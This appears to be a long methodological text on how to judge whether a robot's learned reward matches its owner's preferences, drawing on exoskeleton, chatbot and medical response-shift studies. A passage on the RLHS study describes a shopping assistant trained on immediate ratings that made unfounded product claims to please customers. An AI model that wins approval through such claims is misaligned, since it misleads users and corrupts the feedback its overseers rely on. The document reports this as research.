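A rating shows how much someone approves of one behavior, but not whether they would choose another if they could, and experience may change that choice. In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) let 12 naive and 12 knowledgeable people adjust the assistance from the ankle exoskeletons they were walking in. Touching a blank grid on a screen changed the strength of the motors' peak push and its timing in the stride, but participants didn't know what the grid controlled. According to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022), the researchers rearranged the grid for each test, so people had to find their setting again by feel.

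They did this well, taking 105 seconds on average. The standard deviation of a person's repeated choices averaged 1.7 newton-meters for strength and 1.5 percentage points of the stride for timing. Across the sample, preferences ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-meters and from 54.1% to 59.2% of the stride. A person's scatter was therefore about 15% of the range between people for strength and 29% for timing, so preferences for strength distinguished people more clearly.

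Naive users preferred stronger assistance as the experiment went on, and knowledgeable users preferred more than naive users did. The first finding comes from tracking the same people over time, so it is better evidence that exposure changes preferences. The second depends on who the knowledgeable users were, which the sources describe differently. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* describes them as already experienced with exoskeletons, while Exoskeleton Report says the group included people who had only heard of the technology. If Exoskeleton Report is right, part of the difference may come from beliefs about exoskeletons rather than time spent wearing one.

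A preference can thus be repeatable and still change over time. An algorithm that learned a beginner's preferred assistance strength perfectly on the first trial would have had an outdated estimate by the last trial. This finding comes from exoskeletons, where strong assistance takes practice to use. A robot arm that carries coffee is less physically demanding to use, so preferences about its path may change less, or for different reasons.

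Experience may also change which features people care about. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) came closer to reward learning than Ingraham's study did, because its algorithm inferred a numerical utility for each gait from people's judgments. Three people each tried 40 of 1,750 possible gaits in an exoskeleton that moved their legs. They labeled every gait from "very bad" to "good" and could say whether they preferred it to the one before. The algorithm learned from the first 30 gaits and usually predicted the labels of the last ten to within one category.

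The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered by shuffling its values and measuring the effect on the model's output:

| Feature | Most experienced user | Second most experienced user | New user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Step duration | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Sideways tilt of the pelvis | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Forward tilt of the pelvis | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

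Step duration and sideways tilt mattered most to the two experienced users, and forward tilt mattered most to the new one. With only one new user, we can't tell whether this difference came from experience or from other differences between people, though a beginner who is afraid of falling might well notice being tipped forward. Even among three people with identical experience, one could have differed from the other two. Li and colleagues also warn that the labels were noisy and may have depended on prior experience and the order of the gaits.

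### Preferences in the exoskeleton studies of 2026

More recent work shows that a newcomer's stated preference depends on which settings that person happened to try. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people who had never used an exoskeleton a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip device. The participants settled on a preference in 10.9 minutes on average, after trying a median of 30.5 settings.

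Participants changed only one timing at a time in 97.5% of cases. Individuals explored about half the range that the group covered between them, and some moved a timing in only one direction from where it started. A beginner can therefore sincerely prefer a setting that is only the best of the few they happened to try. Everyone also began from the same setting. Schäfer and colleagues think this had little influence, because people ended up with very different settings, but they recommend randomizing the starting point in future. They fixed the strength of the assistance at 12 newton-meters, so participants could not express a preference about strength, which is the preference that changed with exposure in Ingraham's experiment.

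Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, collected many more judgments per person. Six people each tried 101 settings of an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. Their preferences tended to be more alike at neighboring speeds, so an algorithm could use answers from one speed to help predict preferences at another. With five trials at each speed, the algorithm's predictions had an average correlation of 0.720 with a model fitted to all of a person's answers, compared with 0.644 when answers were not shared between speeds.

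Preferences that were stable across speeds may still change over time. Baek and colleagues suspect that people who felt strong assistance at an awkward moment in the stride may have liked strong assistance less afterward. Their procedure may also have made the answers look more consistent than they were, because anyone who preferred a setting they had rated lower had to answer again until the conflict was gone. The full model used as a reference was estimated from the same people's answers, so matching it doesn't prove that an algorithm found what those people wanted.

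Baek and colleagues suggest that future systems give older feedback less weight. Doing so puts the experienced user's wishes ahead of the beginner's, even on what the beginner should have had.

### Which preferences a correct reward should match

When a person's ranking of behaviors changes, a reward can be correct by the old ranking and wrong by the new one. Each comparison relies on one standard or the other, usually without announcing it:

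| Comparison | Standard it relies on |
|---|---|
| Newcomers rate the learned reward | Preferences before exposure, though other people's |
| Practiced users compare the learned reward with the old one | Preferences after exposure |
| One person rates the robot before and after a week | The earlier standard for the first rating and the later one for the second |
| Users of a learning robot and a fixed one rate them after a week | Preferences after exposure, assuming that both robots changed them equally |
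| Researchers compare the learned reward with demonstrations from before the robot arrived | Preferences before exposure |
| Researchers measure regret under an assigned reward | The experimenter's goal |

The argument for relying on later preferences is that they are better informed. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge which is better. Someone who has never lived with a robot arm can only guess how steady it is or how annoying its slow detours become with repetition.

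Jon Elster made an argument against this in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they can't have without noticing that this is why they stopped, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If later preferences always count, a robot can become correct by wearing its owner down, and it will succeed more easily the worse it is at offering alternatives.

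Suppose the owner of the coffee arm first wanted the cup to stay 35 centimeters from the laptop but, after a month, is content with 15. On the informed reading, the owner had expected the arm to be jerky, but has since watched it make 200 trips without a spill and found that the wide route is slow and brings hot coffee past their elbow. On the adaptive reading, the owner gave up because the arm never took the wide route, however often they demonstrated it. In both cases, the owner would rate the arm 6 and say truthfully that 15 centimeters is fine.

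Elster's account suggests that a preference that adapted to a lack of options should weaken when the options return, while one based on something the person learned should not. To tell the two apart, researchers can make the wide route available, have the arm use both routes for several days, and let the owner choose. An owner who goes back to 35 centimeters had probably resigned themselves to 15, but one who keeps 15 may have learned something or may just be used to it.

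Researchers can check for habit by randomly assigning the route that people live with. Half the owners get an arm that passes at 15 centimeters for a month, half get one that passes at 35, and then everyone tries both. If about 70% of each group chooses 15, the preference doesn't depend on which route they were used to. If 80% of each group chooses the route it already had, people prefer what they are used to, and a high rating from either group is weak evidence that the reward was right to begin with.

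By this test, the change in Ingraham's naive users seems to reflect better-informed preferences more than adaptation to the device. They could choose from the whole range at every trial, and Exoskeleton Report notes that nobody went to the maximum strength, so the device's limits did not determine their preferences. The walkers studied by Luciani and colleagues had no such choice, because a stiff controller moved their legs along a path the researchers had selected. Their growing comfort would be expected if they were adapting to the imposed movement, although they may also have simply relaxed.

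Free choice and long experience don't make a preference fully informed. If the arm spills on one trip in a thousand, an owner has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing 200 trips without an accident. That owner knows far more than a newcomer about the arm's speed and smoothness, but has learned almost nothing about spills, which were the reason they originally wanted 35 centimeters, so the newcomer's caution may be a better guide to that risk.

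## Third-party raters

Newcomers still have to use the robot, and some of them enjoy its novelty. Researchers can instead show the robot's behavior to people who neither taught it nor use it. Someone watching the coffee arm from across the room can't prevent a spill by leaning back at the right moment, as a practiced owner might. They also haven't spent a week teaching the arm, so their standards haven't shifted to suit it and they have no invested effort that might make them lenient.

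Changes in how people taught the robot still affect the results when third parties do the rating, because those changes have already affected the demonstrations and the reward inferred from them. Politeness toward the researcher also remains a problem. The men in the Bangalore phone experiment favored the interviewer's video player even though they had no part in making it. Researchers should therefore hide from raters which robot has learned and which method the laboratory invented.

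The main drawback is that the rater doesn't have the demonstrator's reward function. An outsider asked "is this good?" has to answer from personal taste or from an idea of what most people would like.

### When the owner wants something unusual

An owner with a narrow field of vision might want the arm to bring the cup from straight ahead, where they can see it. Most people would not choose this. In *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods*, Woods, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring a TV remote control to seated people from the front, left and right, and the frontal approach was the least popular.

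Suppose ten people own robot arms that bring them coffee. Nine want the cup brought from the side, and one wants it from the front. One learning method learns every owner's preference correctly, while another brings the cup from the side whatever the owner demonstrates. Owners rate an arm 6 if it does what they want and 2 if it doesn't. Third-party raters give a side approach 6 and a frontal approach 3.

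| Method | Owners' average | Outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|
| Learns each owner's wish | 6.0 | (9 × 6 + 3) / 10 = 5.7 |
| Side approach for everyone | (9 × 6 + 2) / 10 = 5.6 | 6.0 |

The third-party raters rank the two methods in the wrong order, and recruiting more of them would only make that wrong ranking more certain. Their error grows with how much owners' preferences differ, so they would do better judging spilled coffee, which nearly all owners dislike.

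People can differ a good deal in which AI models they prefer. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. The correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall one averaged 0.04 by one statistical method and 0.43 by another. The large gap between methods suggests that some of the disagreement is noise, but even at 0.43, the overall ranking is a poor guide to one person's.

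### Can outsiders predict what one person wants?

Researchers could instead ask raters whether the owner would like the behavior. Relatives make a similar judgment when they choose treatment for a patient who can no longer decide, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites evidence that they are often wrong about what the patient would want.

Strangers also have trouble reading each other's emotions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled the emotions they had expressed. Other people and five AI models then labeled the same posts. The researchers compared these labels with the writers' own, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly added emotions. Raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, raters who differed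 on at least two scored 0.28, and the AI models scored 0.40. A panel that resembles the owner may therefore do slightly better, though reading emotions in a post differs from judging someone's wishes about a robot.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why a predictor can look accurate while knowing little about the individual. They split each survey answer into two parts:

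answer = average answer to that question + this person's deviation from the average

In all four datasets examined, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using an AI model's predictions of individuals. The method that brings every cup from the side likewise succeeds by treating everyone the same.

Ahn and colleagues used one dataset with repeated answers from 2,058 people, a median of about four weeks apart, to separate stable preferences from noise. Of the variance in people's deviations, 61.2% was stable, and the AI model's predictions accounted for 5.28%. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people but cilantro less. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of this question-specific part, and the AI model recovered about 10%.

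The model did much better on questions about which policies people supported than on the rest. Ahn and colleagues suggest that a description of a person helps only when it relates to the question, although they could not rule out that the model had failed to use relevant information. So in a robot study, telling raters that the owner is a cautious 60-year-old accountant probably won't help them judge the path of a cup.

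Examples of the person's own judgments are more relevant. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained their choices aloud. AI models then predicted whether each annotator's new choices would be the first response, the second, or neutral. Giving the recommended model eight of an annotator's earlier choices and explanations raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% for harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness.

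Averaged over all the settings tested, however, the predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most common answer. The people who most often disagreed with the consensus were also the hardest to predict. The owner who wants a frontal approach is one of these people, and would be harmed most by a rater who goes by common norms.

Researchers who use an AI model as the rater should also check its ratings against people's. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B gave personalized responses an average rating of 4.02, while three human annotators gave them 3.18, and the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.38. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may predict individuals better. Researchers can test a new model the same way as the old ones, by checking whether it beats a predictor that gives every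 owner the average answer.

### Telling raters what the owner wanted

One remedy is to show raters the original demonstrations and ask whether the robot does what the owner was trying to show. But the raters then face the same ambiguity as the algorithm. If the laptop never moved during the demonstrations, they may make the same wrong guess about what the owner was avoiding and approve a wrong reward.

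*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that predict patients' wishes. If a patient left relevant evidence, relatives can examine it directly. Otherwise, the prediction relies at best on what patients in general want. Likewise, a demonstration helps raters only with the features it reveals something about.

Raters who have seen the demonstrations may also rate a robot higher for imitating them, although the best robot in Jonnavittula and Losey's joystick study departed from what people had shown. Driving research also suggests that people don't always want imitation. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), only some drivers preferred an automated car that drove as they did, and most preferred a more passive style that adapted to traffic.

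Researchers can also give raters the owner's written priorities. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) did this with answers to programming questions. Six annotators read a description of a user and judged which of two answers served that person better, and were told not to judge correctness. The coffee arm's owner might write: "Bring the cup from straight ahead. Keep it well away from the laptop. I don't mind waiting." A rater who reads this will no longer lower the arm's score for approaching from the front.

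The list's usefulness depends on how well the owner can write it. "Well away" could mean 15 centimeters to one rater and 35 to another, and in the study by Trinh and colleagues, participants who chose their own reward weights didn't follow them perfectly. A list written before the robot arrived can't reflect accommodation to it, but it also leaves out anything the owner has since learned about robot arms.

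Researchers can check whether raters use the list by giving some of them another owner's list. If the arm scores 5.8 with the right list and 5.6 with the wrong one, the raters are probably judging by common norms, or the two owners want much the same thing. If it scores 5.8 and 3.5, they are using the list. Ahn and colleagues ran a similar check by randomly reassigning an AI model's predictions to other people 10,000 times. The predictions explained 4.44% of individual variation when matched to the right people and at most 0.036% when reassigned, so they did contain a small amount of personal information.

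Written priorities work better than demonstrations for unusual owners, because the owner can state a wish that the demonstrations leave unclear. Demonstrations depend less on the owner's choice of words. Raters could have both, since in the study by He and colleagues, adding annotators' spoken reasons to their choices improved predictions.

### Matching robots to their demonstrators

In a matching test, raters watch demonstrations by several owners, then watch the robots those owners taught, and match each robot to its owner. They don't rate their approval of the robots, so a robot with a conventional reward gains nothing from being pleasant to watch.

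If there are n robots and n owners, and raters must use each owner once, a random guess is right for any given robot with probability 1/n. The expected number of correct matches is n × 1/n = 1, however many robots there are. Counting the possible arrangements gives the probability of doing better by luck:

| Robots and owners | Three or more correct by luck | Four or more correct by luck |
|---|---|---|
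| 4 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 8.0% | 1.9% |

Four correct matches are therefore evidence at the usual 5% level for any of these numbers of robots. Three are not enough with five or more robots. (With four robots, anyone who gets three right must get the fourth right as well.)

Thirty raters who match the same six robots to their owners don't amount to thirty independent tests, because they may all rely on the same accidental cue. Using more owners would be better. Researchers could show each of 20 robots to a different rater, along with demonstrations by four people, including the owner who taught it. Guessing would give 5 correct answers on average. The probability of getting 8 or more right by luck is 10.2%, and the probability of getting 9 or more is 4.1%, so 9 would count as evidence.

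If raters can match robots to their owners, this shows that each reward contains something specific to its owner, but the reward may still be incorrect. For example, an arm that exaggerates its owner's dislike of laptops could be the easiest to match. Raters might also recognize a jerky movement that the robot copied, or the owner's kitchen in the background. To remove these cues, all the robots should perform the same new task at the same table, with the same software turning rewards into movements.

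Failures are also hard to interpret. In *PosterMate* (2025), a study of AI agents that give feedback on posters while playing different audience members, 100 outside evaluators struggled to tell which agent had suggested which theme. One theme could suit several agents, just as two owners may want the same thing from a coffee arm. People may also be poor at recognizing anyone's style of movement, including their own. In the 2024 driving study, only 18% of participants clearly recognized a replay of their own driving, and 23% saw no similarity to it.

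Researchers should therefore also test whether raters can pair two sets of demonstrations from the same owner. If raters get 6 of 20 right with the demonstrations and 6 of 20 with the robots, the test was too hard to reveal anything about the rewards. If they get 15 right with the demonstrations and 6 with the robots, the inferred rewards have probably lost what made the owners recognizable.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018) shows a useful way to disguise such a test. Its participants judged simulated cars with an aggressive style, a defensive style, their own style and another participant's. They didn't know that any of the styles might be theirs, and the researchers avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout. Robot studies could also include a robot with another person's style, because a preference for one's own robot means more when the alternative is also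 somebody's personal robot.

### How accommodation gets back in through the video

Outside raters are meant to keep the owner's skill with the robot from affecting the ratings, but they usually watch recordings, and a recording of the owner with the robot can let that skill back in. Suppose that after a week, the owner of a robot arm that serves coffee has learned to put the cup within the gripper's reach and to move an elbow out of the way before the arm arrives. The video shows a smooth delivery, and raters who have never used the arm credit it for the owner's adjustments.

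The recording should show the robot alone or with a new partner. Raters can judge its path across the table from a recording of the robot alone, with a dummy in the owner's chair to help them judge distances. A handover needs a person, and several new partners are better than one because one might be unusually clumsy. Each partner should work with both the learning robot and the fixed-reward robot, in random order and without knowing which is which.

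Suppose raters give the arm 5.8 when they see it with its owner and 4.7 when they see it with new partners. The 1.1-point drop may reflect the owner's skill with the arm, or a correct reward that suits only the owner, such as one for holding the cup at the right height for someone in a wheelchair. If the fixed-reward robot's rating drops just as much when new partners replace its own experienced user, skill is the more likely explanation.

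Hiding the person from view isn't enough, because raters can still see the results of that person's accommodation. *Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used videos of a robot filmed from the point of view of someone walking toward it, so that viewers wouldn't be influenced by that person's appearance or try to interpret their behavior. This is a sensible precaution, but a first-person video of the coffee arm would still show a cup that the owner had placed in exactly the right spot.

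Professional actors can cause the same problem. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot* (Mara, Stein and colleagues, 2021), an actor rehearsed intensively with a robot and its hidden operator until they could perform a conversation identically every time. This suited the study, which needed to keep the scene constant while changing how people saw it. In a test of a learned reward, however, the actor would be one more person who had adapted to the robot.

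### Watching and taking part

Even a fair recording gives raters a different experience from the owner's. Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, with 160 people in four groups of 40. One group moved around a laboratory with a real wheeled robot, and another did the same tasks in a simulation. In the other two groups, each person watched a recording of one participant's session.

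In the first task, people followed the robot along a path. Those who watched the real robot on video rated its competence at 5.05 out of 7, while those who had followed it rated it at 4.65 (p = 0.05). In the second task, the robot led people to pictures, moved away while they counted objects, and came back to meet them. Participants rated its competence higher than viewers did, at 5.56 versus 5.20 (p = 0.022), with the real and simulated robots combined. Both effects were small, and recruitment may have contributed to the first, because the people who met the real robot were local volunteers and everyone else came from an online platform. Still, if the effect of video can change direction between two tasks with the same robot, no standard correction can be applied to video ratings.

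Mara and colleagues showed 120 people a rehearsed conversation with a robot, either live, in a virtual-reality headset, on a 3D screen or on an ordinary screen. The live robot felt more immediate than the one on either screen, but people found it no more likable or eerie and were no keener to buy one. The study could reliably detect only medium or large effects. It suggests that outside raters can probably work from a screen, but it doesn't show how their ratings compare with those of users, because even the live audience only watched.

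The Hertfordshire trials compared users with viewers, but the same people filled both roles. In the pilot by Woods and colleagues, 15 people had the robot bring them a remote control in person and also watched it do so for an actor on video. The researchers report about 60% agreement between the live and video versions on the most preferred approach direction and 85% on the least preferred, and conclude that video has potential for developing and piloting live trials.

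Those percentages are less impressive when compared with the agreement that common preferences alone would produce. Of the 14 people who stated a favorite direction in both versions, 8 (57%) chose the same one twice. But most people favored the left or the right, so randomly pairing live answers with video answers would give 44% agreement. For the least preferred direction, nearly everyone chose the front, so random pairing would give 74%. The pilot therefore shows that video captures what people generally dislike, but it is much weaker evidence that video captures one person's preference, which a test of a personal reward needs.

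The Hertfordshire group followed this with a study of 42 people in a rented apartment, where the robot brought them snacks as they sat or stood in different places. Comfort ratings were again similar live and on video. Efficiency ratings agreed less well in one situation, when people were seated at a table. They judged approaches from in front to be more efficient on video but had no significant preference live.

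Hauser and colleagues had more success at predicting live results from video. They showed 385 people an online video of a four-legged robot that needed someone to open a door. In one version the robot waited, and in another it looked at the person and asked for help. Viewers rated its social intelligence 0.68 points higher on a five-point scale when it asked. When 26 people met the robot in person, 13 for each version, the difference was 0.52 points in the same direction.

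Video predicted people's behavior less well when the robot only waited. Online viewers gave an average of 3.37 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint, when asked whether the person in the video responded as they would have. In person, only 1 of 13 people opened the door for the waiting robot, compared with 11 of 13 when it asked. The two samples differed in age, but viewers may also find it easy to imagine noticing what a robot needs.

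These studies conflict most over whether watching a robot on video changes how highly people rate it. They give more support for using video to compare robot behaviors, at least when the difference is as obvious as asking for help versus staying silent. A researcher therefore can't assume that the difference between an owner's live rating and an outsider's video rating is accommodation. If the owner gives the coffee arm 6.0 and outsiders give it 5.6, the gap is no larger than the one Tsoi and colleagues found between watching and taking part.

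A better comparison uses two robots, one with the learned reward and one with the old reward. Suppose the owner rates them 6.0 and 4.5, while outsiders who have read the owner's priorities rate recordings of the same robots 5.6 and 4.1. The owner and the outsiders both prefer the learned reward by 1.5 points, and comparing these differences cancels out any shift that affects all video ratings equally. If the outsiders' difference were only 0.3 points, the owner might have accommodated to the new robot, or might care about something missing from the stated priorities. Asking owners to rate the same recordings would at least remove the difference between watching and taking part.

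## Judgments made later, away from the robot

Owners know their own wishes better than any outsider does, so researchers may prefer to have the owner judge again under different conditions. They take the coffee arm away after the owner has had it for a month. Days later, the owner judges what it did from unlabeled recordings, or from results such as the number of spills.

This design usually changes three things at once. Time has passed, the robot is absent, and the owner knows more about the consequences. They reduce different kinds of accommodation:

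| What changes | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Unearned credit that fades, such as excitement or gratitude | Lasting changes in standards |
| Absence of the robot | The effect of the owner's skill, if recordings show the robot alone | Standards formed while living with the robot |
| Knowledge of consequences | Unearned credit based on hopes that proved wrong | Changes in what the owner wants |

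As with outside raters, none of them undoes changed teaching.

If the rating drops after all three changes, researchers can't tell which one caused it. They can find out by randomly assigning owners to four groups, each differing from the one before by a single change. Suppose the average ratings are:

- 6.0 from owners who rate the arm on the last day, while using it
- 5.6 from owners who rate unlabeled recordings on the last day
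- 5.5 from owners who rate the recordings a week later
- 4.9 from owners who rate them a week later and also learn how often the arm spilled

Moving from use to recordings then accounts for 0.4 points of the drop, delay for 0.1 and knowledge of the spills for 0.6. The first figure includes the difference between watching and taking part. As in the exoskeleton study, these amounts could change if the steps came in a different order. Each owner should rate only once, because someone who has given the arm a 6 may repeat that score to be consistent.

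### Rating a chatbot after seeing the outcome

Research on chatbots provides evidence of how knowing the consequences affects people's judgments. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which teaches a model to produce the answers that raters prefer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are partly rating a prediction of its consequences. For example, a shopper may be pleased to hear that a television has 8K resolution without knowing whether it does.

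The researchers trained one shopping assistant on judgments made right after each conversation and another on judgments made after a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. During training, a larger AI model played both the customer and the judge. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people recruited online.

Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, and half used each assistant. The researchers assigned a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and hid the products' features so that people had to ask about them. Participants decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

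| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Based on immediate ratings alone, the assistants would have seemed about equally good. With the first assistant, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with utility (p = 0.47).

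The later ratings had a built-in advantage because the researchers told buyers the main fact that determined their utility. Participants may also have guessed that they were supposed to lower their ratings after hearing that a purchase had failed. The median participant finished in just under five minutes, so the study tested the effect of knowing the consequences, not the effect of delay.

### What hindsight can correct in a robot

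Let U(outcome, θ) be how good an outcome is for a person with preferences θ. Liang and colleagues' argument then comes down to two lines:

Immediate rating: the average of U(outcome, θ) over the outcomes the person expects

Hindsight rating: U(outcome, θ) for the outcome that happened

Hindsight replaces expectations with facts, but θ appears in both lines. In the chatbot study θ was an assigned requirement and couldn't change, whereas a robot owner's preferences can. Suppose two owners learn that the arm passed within 5 centimeters of the laptop on 30 of its 200 trips. One had assumed that the arm kept its distance and lowers the rating from 6 to 3. The other has stopped minding near misses and still gives it a 6. Hindsight has corrected the first owner's mistaken belief, but it can't undo the change in the second owner's preferences.

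People who see only one outcome also learn little about the alternatives. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulated conversations, the assistant trained on hindsight recommended a $950 dishwasher, claiming it was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got a suitable product and had no reason to complain. Likewise, the owner of an arm that never spills may not realize that a faster route would have been just as safe. Researchers can show recordings of other routes alongside the one the arm took.

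Some consequences are too rare to appear within a month. Researchers could simulate 1,000 trips with the learned reward and tell the owner how many ended in a spill. The simulation may not have to be perfect. In a test with simulated customers, an assistant trained on immediate judgments had an average utility of −0.71. Training on simulated outcomes raised this to 0.18 with a strong model as the simulator and 0.12 with a much weaker one. But the simulator in that test checked a product's features, which is easier than predicting whether coffee will spill.

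### Measuring a change in standards

Medical researchers have long studied response shift, because patients' standards can change during an illness. According to *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021), the term comes from education research, where Howard and colleagues used it to explain why people's self-ratings disagreed with interviews. Researchers often measure it with the then-test, in which patients re-rate their earlier state by their present standards. In a study of glioma surgery, *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a nurse stressed that patients should make a new judgment and not try to copy their old answer.

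McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, give the example of a man who rates his health 3 out of 10 at first and 5 six months later. Looking back, he now rates his earlier health 9, because he hadn't known how bad his symptoms could get. The then-test splits the change in two:

final − first = (final − then) + (then − first)

5 − 3 = (5 − 9) + (9 − 3)

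The ratings rose by 2 points, but by his present standards his health fell by 4. The 6-point difference comes from the change in his standards, assuming he remembers his earlier health correctly.

The same calculation applies to the coffee arm. Suppose its owner's rating rises from 4 to 6, and the owner now rates the arm's first-day behavior 5.5. By the owner's present standards, the arm improved by only 0.5 points, and the other 1.5 points of the increase come from a more lenient standard. If the owner instead rates the first day 3, the arm improved by 3 points and the owner became stricter by 1.

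The then-test uses the owner's memory to estimate Y(r₀, h₁), the missing rating of the old reward by an experienced owner. The estimate reflects the owner's new standards but not their new skill, because they were a beginner during the deliveries they recall.

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) found a fairly small shift in medicine, with a median then-test effect of 0.22 standard deviations. If robot ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a shift of that size would be about a quarter of a point. This is only a rough guide, because living with a robot is different from being ill.

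Shifts of this kind can still affect a study's results. *Impact of response shift on change in patient-reported outcomes* (Verdam, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 studies. Among the 71 then-test studies with enough information, 79% had at least one conclusion that changed after adjusting for response shift, usually about the size or statistical significance of a change. Only 8% had a changed decision, such as whether a treatment worked. Among studies that used structural equation models, which look for shifts in how a patient's answers relate to one another, only 29% had any changed conclusion. How much response shift appears to matter may therefore depend on the method.

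Across all methods, adjustment changed the size category of 158 results, 115 of which became larger. If robot owners behaved like these patients, their unadjusted ratings would understate change more often than exaggerate it. But the same pattern would appear if patients remembered their earlier state as worse than it was.

### The problem of memory

McPhail and Haines tested how much memory matters with 101 older hospital patients, whose median stay was 38 days. At discharge, the patients rated their present health, then rated their health at admission again, and finally tried to recall the rating they had given at admission. The averages on a 100-point scale were:

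| Rating | Average |
|---|---|
| Health at admission, rated at the time | 63.2 |
| Health at discharge | 72.5 |
| Health at admission, rated again at discharge | 45.7 |
| Recalled admission rating | 47.5 |

The ordinary calculation shows an improvement of 9.3 points, and the then-test shows 26.7. But patients recalled their original rating as 15.7 points lower than it was. Correcting for this error reduces the then-test improvement to 11.0 points, close to the ordinary figure. McPhail and Haines conclude that poor recall explains much of the disagreement between the two methods.

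The correction is less conclusive than it looks. Written out, it is:

(final − then) + (recalled − first) = (final − first) + (recalled − then)

The corrected figure equals the ordinary one whenever patients give the same answer to the then-test and the recall question. Their answers may match because their standards haven't changed. But they answered the questions one after the other, and some may not have distinguished between them, or may have inferred their earlier answer from how they now saw the past. In that case, the correction would remove a real change in standards along with the memory error.

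Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, asked 24 cancer patients to think aloud as they answered questions before and after radiotherapy. Patients referred to the same period and described it similarly to the first time in only 60 of 162 answers on the then-test, the retrospective pretest. They also did not reliably apply their present standards to the past. Their standard of comparison differed between the final rating and the then-test in 83 cases, and between the first and final ratings in 70.

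The strict coding counted a woman as inconsistent for comparing her earlier life with her present one, which is arguably what people are supposed to do in a then-test. But some patients seemed to infer their earlier state from their current one. A robot owner might likewise reason that the arm must have been worse at first, since they have spent a month teaching it. In that case, the then-test would show improvement even if the arm had not improved.

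Defenders of the method reply that first ratings can be less accurate than ratings made later from memory. *Retrospective Pretest*, an article on evaluating professional training, reports that when people had not known enough to judge their starting level, Howard and colleagues got better estimates by asking them afterward. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that retrospective ratings agreed better with an objective measure of change. A newcomer's first rating of a robot arm could likewise be less accurate than one made later from memory.

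Adjusting for response shift does not always bring results closer to other measures of patients' health. It did not in *Response shift after coronary revascularization*, which used a structural equation model instead of a then-test. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of knee surgery, counted only shifts of at least 10% of the scale to allow for memory errors, but states that no valid method can separate these errors from changes in patients' standards.

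*Item response theory and factor analysis*, a breast cancer study, cites a guideline that recommends a control group of people who have no reason to experience response shift. For the coffee arm, this group could be people who try it once, rate the session, and rate it again a month later without using a robot in between. If their ratings of the first day rise by 0.9 points and owners' ratings rise by 1.5, living with the arm accounts for about 0.6 points of the owners' increase.

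### Replacing memory with recordings

Researchers can record the paths a robot arm takes on its first day and have the owner rate the recordings that day and again a month later. Because the paths are identical, any change in the score must come from the owner.

Sébille and colleagues describe a similar method in medicine, in which patients rate the same written description of a health state at different times. They warn that ratings of states outside a patient's experience may change for irrelevant reasons. This is less of a problem with the coffee arm, because the owner has seen it at work.

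On the second occasion, researchers should mix first-day and last-day recordings without labels. Suppose the owner gave the first-day paths 4.2 at first and gives them 5.3 now, while the last-day paths get 5.9. The owner has become 1.1 points more lenient, and the new paths are 0.6 points better than the old ones. Owners who don't know which paths are new can't rate them higher just because of the month of teaching. Researchers can check whether owners can tell by asking them to guess which paths came from the last day.

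### Biases that delay adds

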